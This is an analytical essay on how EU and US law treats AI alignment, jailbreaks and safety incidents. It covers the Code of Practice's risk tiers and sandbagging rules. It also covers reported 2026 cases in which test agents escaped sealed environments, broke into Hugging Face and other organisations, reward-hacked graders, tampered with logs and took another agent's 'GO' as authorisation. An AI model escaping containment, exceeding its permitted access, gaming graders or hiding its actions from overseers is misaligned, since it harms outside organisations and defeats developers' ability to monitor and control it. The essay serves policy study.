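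Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a different boundary in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of several dozen language models a single score for general capability, based on ordinary benchmarks, and measured how closely that score correlated with results on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of them, including TruthfulQA, which is meant to test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions but on which models with more general knowledge did better. For other measures, such as resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was weak or negative. They concluded that a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, and that safety research should pursue goals that can be separated from general capability.

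Those models are long out of date and the correlations may have changed, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If a safety score rises automatically as models improve, it doesn't show whether anyone did any safety work. The MASK benchmark, a 2025 follow-up by Ren and colleagues, tried to apply this argument by separating honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers without pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so the benchmark measures something that scale alone didn't provide at the time. The broken link to last year's X-ray is the same kind of test.

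Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, by contrast, a project that aims to reduce harm belongs to AI safety even if it does so by making the model more capable. A product safety engineer would agree. If a larger classifier cuts missed pneumonias from 40 to 20, the risk falls by half, whether or not the improvement is separable from general capability.

Both positions are reasonable because they serve different decisions. A hospital choosing a product should count every reduction in harm, whatever caused it. A foundation deciding which research to fund has good reason to prefer work that ordinary commercial progress won't produce anyway, so Ren and colleagues' test is more useful there. Applying that test to a risk file would be a mistake, because it would exclude the improved classifier. It would also be a mistake to treat a lower rate of missed pneumonias as evidence that the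 assistant reports its own failures.

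## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models: where alignment enters the rules

The X-ray company buys the language model in its assistant from a supplier. If that model is among the most capable on the market, the supplier has duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, whatever its customers use the model for. If the model's output tends to conceal shortcuts, that can therefore be a legal problem for the supplier even if nobody can show that it affected a patient. The word "alignment" appears in the texts around Article 55, though not in the article itself.

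### Two meanings of "alignment" in the Act

Recital 110 describes the dangers that general-purpose models could pose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, international approaches have identified risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital treats alignment as a property that a model may lack, and distinguishes that lack from misuse. A model that a criminal tricks into causing harm is therefore a different case from one whose training gave it the wrong aims.

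The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documents that providers must keep. Providers of models with systemic risk must describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. Alignment here means a stage of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. People or other models typically compare the model's answers, and developers then train it further to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

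A developer can complete that stage without achieving the property. Suppose the supplier rewarded its model for answers that users accepted without changes, as the X-ray assistant's developer rewarded signed reports. The supplier could truthfully fill in the annex's entry on alignment even if the model had learned to leave out awkward findings. All providers of general-purpose models must document, as applicable, what the model "is designed to optimise for". That entry would be more informative, because a reader who found "answers accepted without changes" there could guess what might go wrong.

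### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

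The law presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice covers these models. Independent experts drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to restrict the duties to risks at the frontier of capability.

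Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as offering one. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions less administrative work and more legal certainty as the benefits.

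Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" is a lower standard, since a supplier can't foresee every use of a general model. But they point out that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both, so the difference may be an accident of the English text.

### From sources of risk to a decision

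Under the chapter, a provider writes a general *Framework* for managing systemic risks and a *Model Report* for each model. Before release, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

It must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it always has to include these four:

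| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers |

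The definition of loss of control concerns what people can still do to the model. A model that nobody can switch off has escaped control even if its goals are good, while a model with bad goals that its developer can easily switch off has not, although it is a warning. The chapter lists misalignment as a possible source of this risk, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

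The chapter sorts the sources of systemic risk into groups. *Capabilities* are what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or recognising that someone is testing it. *Propensities* are what it tends to do. *Affordances* are features of its setting that give it opportunities, such as access to tools or weak human oversight. For the X-ray assistant, being able to tell a test from ordinary work is a capability, tending to leave out more findings in ordinary work than in tests is a propensity, and having permission to edit patient records is an affordance.

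The list of propensities has separate entries for "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". The separation is useful because a model that helps a user hide a missed diagnosis matches that user's intent but violates wider values. The list also includes discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, "lack of performance reliability", lawlessness and power-seeking. An alignment researcher would call power-seeking a form of misalignment and would probably treat unreliability as an ordinary defect, but the chapter treats them equally.

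The chapter uses "safety" in two senses. "Risks to safety" are one type of risk, which includes major accidents. "Safety mitigations" are measures against any type of risk, such as training a model to refuse requests, filtering its outputs or limiting who can use it. A filter against election propaganda is a safety mitigation even though the danger is to democracy.

### Evaluations that a model might recognise

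Providers must run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The methods in the chapter include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. They also include *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault in order to study that fault.

Test results must have *external validity*, meaning they are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Providers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance. The chapter's definition of deception explicitly covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The X-ray company could plausibly argue that product law doesn't yet require it to check whether its assistant behaves differently when tested, but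 its supplier would find it much harder to argue that the Code doesn't require this check.

The supplier must normally bring in independent evaluators too. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is enough time for an evaluation team to assess most systemic risks.

Google's finding about undisclosed shortcuts had no obvious place in a product's risk file, but it fits easily into a Model Report. The chapter mentions filtering out training data that could make a model's written reasoning unfaithful. Providers must report the limits of their safeguards, such as training that makes later misbehaviour harder to identify. If the model's reasoning becomes harder for humans to read, that also counts as relevant information. A provider that saw the effect Google found in a production model should tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

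The X-ray company might still never hear about it, because Model Reports go to the AI Office. Providers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing public scrutiny.

### Risk tiers

For each of the four specified risks, a provider has to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must base them on capabilities and may add propensities or risk estimates. An invented set for loss of control might look like this:

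| Tier | Result when testers tell the model to evade monitoring | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No success in 1,000 attempts | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Success in up to 1 attempt in 100 | A second model checks every action |
| 3 | Success more often than that | No release |

The provider then explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the chance that a test underestimated the model or that someone gets around a safeguard. The provider also sets the acceptable level of risk itself, as companies do under the draft product standard.

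CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting them to suit a release. That is broadly right, but a provider may update its Framework, so a company whose model falls in tier 3 could redefine the tiers and release it. The company would have to justify the new tiers, record the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator would at least see the change.

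### Does the Code require alignment?

A provider can comply by showing that its systemic risks are acceptable, without having to show that its model is aligned. The European Commission's chapter gives the Framework's purpose as keeping systemic risks acceptable, and requires every commitment to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating those risks. It lists misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk, and providers may leave model propensities out of their risk tiers.

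To assign the invented tiers, testers instruct the model to evade monitoring, so they learn whether it can but not whether it would try on its own. A model that constantly tries and always fails would be in tier 1. Conversely, a model that carries out every request, including a terrorist's request for a nerve agent, is perfectly aligned with its user's intent but poses an unacceptable risk.

Providers will arguably have to test for alignment anyway, because the chapter requires them to assess loss of control and to estimate its probability as well as its severity. Suppose a tier 2 model performs a million tasks a day and gets past the safeguards once in every 1,000 attempts. If it tries in every task, it succeeds 1,000 times a day. If it tries in one task out of 100,000, it makes 10 attempts a day and succeeds about once in 100 days. To find out which figure is closer, the provider has to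 test the model's alignment by measuring how often it tries.

The argument works only for models that could do serious damage if they tried. If a model would fail every time, the provider can assume the worst about its aims and still report a low risk. A provider with very strong safeguards could do the same for a more capable model. The wording also gives providers some room to avoid the question. Evaluations must cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a provider may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate" without counting attempts.

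So the Code makes alignment testing necessary in practice whenever a provider's safety case depends on its model behaving well. As models become harder to contain, more providers will rely on good behaviour in their safety cases.

The exemption for *similarly safe or safer models* is a weak spot. It spares a provider some work, including outside evaluation, when a new model resembles one that has already gone through the process. The benchmarks used to compare the two models measure only capabilities. For propensities, the provider only has to be unaware of any difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A new version could have the same scores as the old one but hide more of its shortcuts, and a provider that hadn't looked for the change might not know. The provider does lose the exemption if it has other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased,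 and a change in training like the one Google tested should arguably count as such grounds.

### Reporting what the model is meant to do

The chapter addresses alignment most directly by requiring the provider to specify in the Model Report how it intends the model to operate. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the *system prompt*, the instructions it receives before a user writes anything. Many developers call a document that describes intended behavior in this way a model specification.

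Alignment is a match between how a model behaves and how it is meant to behave, and a specification describes the intended behaviour. Without a specification, an official who sees a model refuse to discuss an election can't tell whether the refusal is a fault or a policy.

The chapter doesn't regulate what the specification contains, beyond the general limit on systemic risk. A company could specify that its model should recommend the company's own products, and a model that did so would be aligned with the specification, though perhaps not with its users. The chapter also doesn't require the provider to report how often the model departs from its specification. The provider has to describe the model's propensities only at a high level, along with any test results relevant to systemic risks. An official could compare this description with the specification, but if the specification tells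 the model never to omit a medical finding, the official might have no figure for how often it does.

### One jailbreak under several headings

Suppose somebody discovers a long role-play prompt that makes the supplier's model ignore its restrictions. An insurance claimant pastes it into the notes field of the X-ray product, so that the assistant describes an injury he doesn't have. Another person uses it in the supplier's own chatbot to ask for help with a nerve agent. A machine learning researcher would call both cases failures of adversarial robustness. EU texts classify them like this:

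| Text | Heading | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Cybersecurity, most likely | The X-ray company |
| Article 55, on evaluation | Adversarial testing | The model's supplier |
| Article 55, on protection, with Recital 115 | Cybersecurity | The model's supplier |
| Code of Practice, Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations | The model's supplier |

The third row depends on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, which includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the things cybersecurity protection should consider. Nolte and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity in Article 55 covers much of what researchers study as adversarial robustness. The recital also mentions accidental leakage of a model, so an accident can be a cybersecurity matter for general-purpose models, though not under Article 15.

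The Code deals with jailbreaks under safety rather than security. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The Code therefore uses "robust" as researchers do, although Article 15 of the AI Act reserves "robustness" for errors and faults.

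Placing jailbreaks under Commitment 5 instead of Commitment 6 has a practical advantage. Commitment 6 exempts any model less capable than one whose *weights* (its parameters) anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, so the provider of such a model still has a duty under the Code to resist jailbreaks.

A company that hasn't signed the Code can't use the Code's headings to justify doing nothing about jailbreaks. Even if it encrypts its weights and checks its employees, it would be ignoring part of Recital 115 and its duty under Article 55 to test for such attacks with a view to mitigating the risks.

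### Who fixes it

At the supplier, the security team usually protects the weights, staff accounts and data centres, while a safety team trains the model to refuse requests and maintains the filters. A hacker who finds the role-play prompt may well report it through a bug bounty, a reward scheme that security teams often run. Each team could conclude that jailbreaks are the other's responsibility, the security team from reading the Code and the safety team from reading Recital 115.

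The supplier can avoid this by giving each jailbreak a single owner and citing the fix under both headings. Commitment 8 of the Code helps because it assigns responsibility by role. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks, someone without those responsibilities has to support and monitor the work, and separate roles cover oversight and assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on this commitment with a detailed checklist, because the division of responsibilities most needed clarification.

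The X-ray company also has duties under Article 15. It can't retrain the supplier's model, but it can limit who writes in the notes field and check drafts against the classifier's result. A supplier's statement that it has "robust safety mitigations" may refer only to dangers like nerve agents, so the company should ask whether the testers tried to make the model falsify a document.

The headings matter less once harm has occurred, because the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. The supplier must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

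Some alignment failures are the security team's responsibility. The chapter's definition of *insider threats* includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Providers have to guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages its work, and the measures include isolated test environments and checks on training data. Engineers who design these environments are partly working to limit what a misaligned model could do, even if they never use the word "alignment".

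### The missing robustness duty

Nolte and colleagues found that the Act contains no explicit requirement of distributional robustness for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. Article 55 covers attacks and systemic risks but has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15. They suggest that political negotiations may explain the gap, since the Commission's original proposal didn't deal with general-purpose models. Such a requirement would also be hard to apply in practice, because it needs a range of conditions in which performance should hold, and a model that can be used for almost any task has no obvious range.

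Suppose a hospital replaces typed notes with automatic transcripts full of small errors, and the share of findings the X-ray assistant omits rises from 1 to 5 percent. The supplier hasn't breached any robustness duty. The X-ray company has to solve the problem under Article 15, by correcting the transcripts, changing supplier or adding a check. The company would be wise to test for this before signing a contract.

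They presented their paper in June 2025, a few weeks before the Code came out, and the Code filled only part of the gap. The chapter lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, and Recital 110 already named model reliability as an influence on systemic risks. A provider therefore has to consider unreliability where it could lead to a systemic risk. If the same model helped to run electricity networks in several countries and made serious mistakes during an unusual heatwave, a resulting blackout might qualify, but findings omitted from one hospital's reports would not.

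Even for the electricity networks, the Code doesn't set a level of robustness. The provider could make the risk acceptable by forbidding that use, without improving how the model performs in unusual weather. The finding still holds, and companies that build on these models shouldn't assume that a supplier that follows the Code has tested for distribution shift.

### Signatories and their vocabulary

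Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. It still has to comply with the Act by other means.

According to the European Commission, providers without a systemic-risk model may sign the chapter voluntarily and specify which of their models it will cover, so a signature doesn't mean that a company has such a model. The Code is separate from a newer code on transparency, which more than 180 organisations had signed by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

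Companies' own documents partly follow the Code's vocabulary. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report separates alignment from jailbreaks, as does the Code, where misalignment is a source of loss of control and jailbreaks test the safety mitigations. The press also uses "aligns" to mean that a company's practices match a document, which is unrelated to a model's aims. For example, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

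Documents with the same headings may still differ too much in content to be compared. CSET cited reviews from before the Code took effect which found that almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Code requires signatories to do both, but each signatory still defines its own risk tiers.

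### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

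The public descriptions of these requests don't mention alignment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that in October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Some of the requests concern AI agents that left their test environments. The questions are not public, so the AI Office may have asked about propensities under "safety".

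The AI Office also has limited staff to judge the answers. In 2025, the experts who drafted the chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the same experts had requested.

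Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that better access to models won't be enough, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She adds that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

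Her claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the Code. They have to justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office, explain why they went ahead with a release, and record key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. She is right that the answers are hard to compare. Two providers could both rate loss of control as "moderate" in their Model Reports, even if one measured how often its model tries to evade monitoring and the other measured only whether its model can.

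## AI agents that left their test environments: one kind of event under several laws

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been testing their models' hacking ability without some of the safeguards used in their public products. Neither had asked the agents to attack a real organisation.

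### What the companies disclosed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents got stuck on difficult hacking exercises and tried to cheat by finding the answers. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of this. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

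A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the company did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, after a security alert. It linked the tests to the Hugging Face breach the next day. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude released harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems.

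The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

### Four ways to describe the events

A security engineer would call both cases containment failures followed by intrusions. Network logs and configuration records are enough to establish this, regardless of what the agents were trying to do. The agents' aim matters more when deciding how to fix the problem. Closing the open connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI rebuilt the affected part of its systems on 8 July, but according to its timeline, agents got back on the internet by another route the same day.

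Alignment researchers would ask whether the agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them or pursued the assigned goal by means that nobody intended. OpenAI calls the conduct misaligned and attributes much of it to reward hacking, which is the second kind. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept hacking because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. (OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.) An agent seeking a high score would behave this way. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group, which looks more like a new goal.

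To help separate the two explanations, researchers could rebuild the situation in a secure environment and tell the agents partway through that they had already received full marks. Agents that were pursuing only the score should then stop, while agents that had come to seek access for its own sake would continue.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). This assessment is convincing for the early part of each run, when Claude had good reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that the models that carried on after recognising a real system assumed it was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

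To test Anthropic's explanation, researchers could repeat the exercise with an accurate prompt and a list of permitted targets. If Opus 4.7 still attacked companies that weren't on the list, a false belief about the environment couldn't be the whole cause. However, the researchers would have to use a sealed imitation of the internet, and a model that recognised the imitation could again assume it was allowed to attack anything in it.

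Product safety starts by establishing who suffered what harm. Neither company reported any injuries. Under the draft European standard on risk management, Claude's access to several hundred rows of data would still count as a harm if the rows included personal information, which Anthropic doesn't specify. The cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers probably wouldn't count, since it affects nobody's health or rights.

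The victims also had no connection to the product. A risk file for the X-ray assistant would normally cover patients and hospital staff. If the assistant could use the internet, the file would also have to cover organisations that had never heard of it.

Robustness researchers would compare the test environment with the training environment. Anthropic's incidents may involve a distribution shift, since most of the company's hacking evaluations have no internet connection and these had one. To confirm this, researchers would need to know whether Claude's training exercises also had no internet connection.

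OpenAI's incident fits that description less well. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system and passed data to each other without permission. Training reinforced some of the probing. The model then behaved similarly in the evaluation, so it was repeating learned behaviour in a fairly familiar setting. If agents misbehave about as often in training as they do elsewhere, distribution shift isn't the cause.

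OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test without those protections can therefore overstate how often the public product would attempt this, though the lower rate doesn't show that the model's training was sound.

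Another failure resembled a jailbreak, in which the attacker was another copy of a model that OpenAI was testing. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation.

There is better independent evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the security failure. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated the behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of both.

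### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests to leading providers included a question about whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

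The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. The Commission confirms only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

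The main legal doubt is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out.

### Does the research exemption put testing out of reach?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. In addition, the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55 concerns models that a provider has placed on the market.

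Bloomberg's sources gave the counter-argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, "development" would cover much less, though it would still cover the training that developers often continue after release.

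The case for the Article 2(8) exemption is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which never went on sale. But OpenAI reports that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, also copied private data from Hugging Face to a public location. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If any of these models was already on the EU market when it was tested, Article 2(8) wouldn't cover the testing, because it exempts only testing done before release. The Commission can settle this by comparing the test dates with the release dates.

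A further argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and these tests ended up in the real world. This argument is weaker because the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned to involve outside organisations.

An exemption makes sense because researchers would do fewer experiments if each one required the paperwork for a finished product. But as Küsters points out, developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, so the exemption applies just when they know least about a model. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights of certified aircraft. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, perhaps through the Code of Practice, how companies should report accidents during testing.

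### Serious incidents and loss of control in the EU

Even without the exemption, an event has to be reported only if it is serious enough. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case best. Its fifteen-day deadline is for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something unintended but causes no concrete harm.

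*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes another OpenAI incident, from May 2026, in which thousands of agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI filed an incident report anyway, but The Next Web could not establish which duty the report was meant to satisfy.

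A Commission spokesperson said of the German case that it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI failed to direct its agents for days, but it could stop them once it understood what was happening. Whether this counts as a loss of control under the Code depends on how reliably a regulator expects a developer to be able to direct its models. Knowing how long agents kept acting after the first order to stop, and whether any of them worked against that order, would help answer this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are possible.

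### California: SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply its four categories to the Hugging Face breach:

| Critical safety incident | Does the breach qualify? |
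|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | No, even if OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, with further conditions | Arguably |

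The third category uses the terms an alignment researcher would look for, but it applies only if someone is hurt. It would not cover an agent that escaped its developer's control for a month and broke into a hundred companies without hurting anyone.

The fourth category, on deception, doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

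Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs, which makes deception easier to argue. But the agents did this to make the scoring program accept a cheat, and a company could reply that fooling a grader isn't the same as subverting its monitoring. Evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI used those logs to supervise the agents would settle the question.

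KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Their reading is better, because the clause wouldn't need the word "designed" if it covered every evaluation. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

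Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited damage and came nowhere near mass injury. But the condition concerns risk, so the damage doesn't need to have happened. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions models that evade their developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the breach was a small example of both. A regulator could reasonably decide that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

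California's emergency services office decided that the breach was not reportable under SB 53. One of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the logs. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general has opened his own investigation. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

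Anthropic's incidents are even less likely to qualify under the deception clause. Anthropic had unintentionally misinformed Claude about the environment, and nothing in the company's account suggests that Claude tried to mislead Anthropic.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act can't apply to any of these events. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note on the law firm Wiley's website, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

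An identical breach in 2027 would not clearly be reportable either. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", followed by a deception clause. Arnold and Llerena confirm that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York requires faster reporting, however, within 72 hours according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that reports must also state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, so the law was plainly written with some pre-release incidents in mind.

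The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have fit these events much better. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists several kinds of "safety incident" that required no injury, only evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. They included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

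OpenAI's agents would probably have met both descriptions. Anthropic's incidents fit the second more easily, because the isolation failed while Claude was largely doing what Anthropic had asked. In both cases, people would still have argued about the increase in risk, but nobody would have had to prove deception. However, the first description is so broad that, without the condition about risk, it would include an agent that tidies a folder without being asked.

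### When the model is the source of the threat

Such events are hard to classify under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Suppose the X-ray assistant needs an old scan to finish a report, finds a doctor's password in a note, and uses it to search another hospital's records. The assistant isn't an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5, because it is the product itself. Its actions also don't fit easily among the errors, faults and inconsistencies in paragraph 4, because it hasn't crashed or misread anything.

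A lawyer could call the training that led to this behaviour a fault, and that is probably the better argument. But the usual remedies for faults, such as a backup server, would not prevent the behaviour, because the assistant could do the same thing from the backup. The company would do better to treat the behaviour as a risk under Article 9 and limit what the assistant can access.

For the other hospital, this is an ordinary break-in by an outsider, and the hospital's security duties are the same whether the outsider was a person or a program. The case is difficult only on the developer's side. Among the EU texts, the Code of Practice deals with that difficulty best, because it lists models among possible insider threats and misalignment among the sources of loss of control.

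The state laws also recognise that a model can cause trouble by itself, but they make few such cases reportable. If an agent writes in its reasoning, "This is probably unauthorised, but I need the answer", and then breaks into a company, neither California nor New York would require a report, because the agent hid nothing from its developer and injured nobody. Some of OpenAI's agents were about that open in their reasoning. If the agent also falsified its logs, the incident might be reportable, even though the company would be no worse off.

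Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report any event involving loss of control or deception, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details later, in confidence. A regulator would receive more reports about minor events this way, but a short notice takes little effort.

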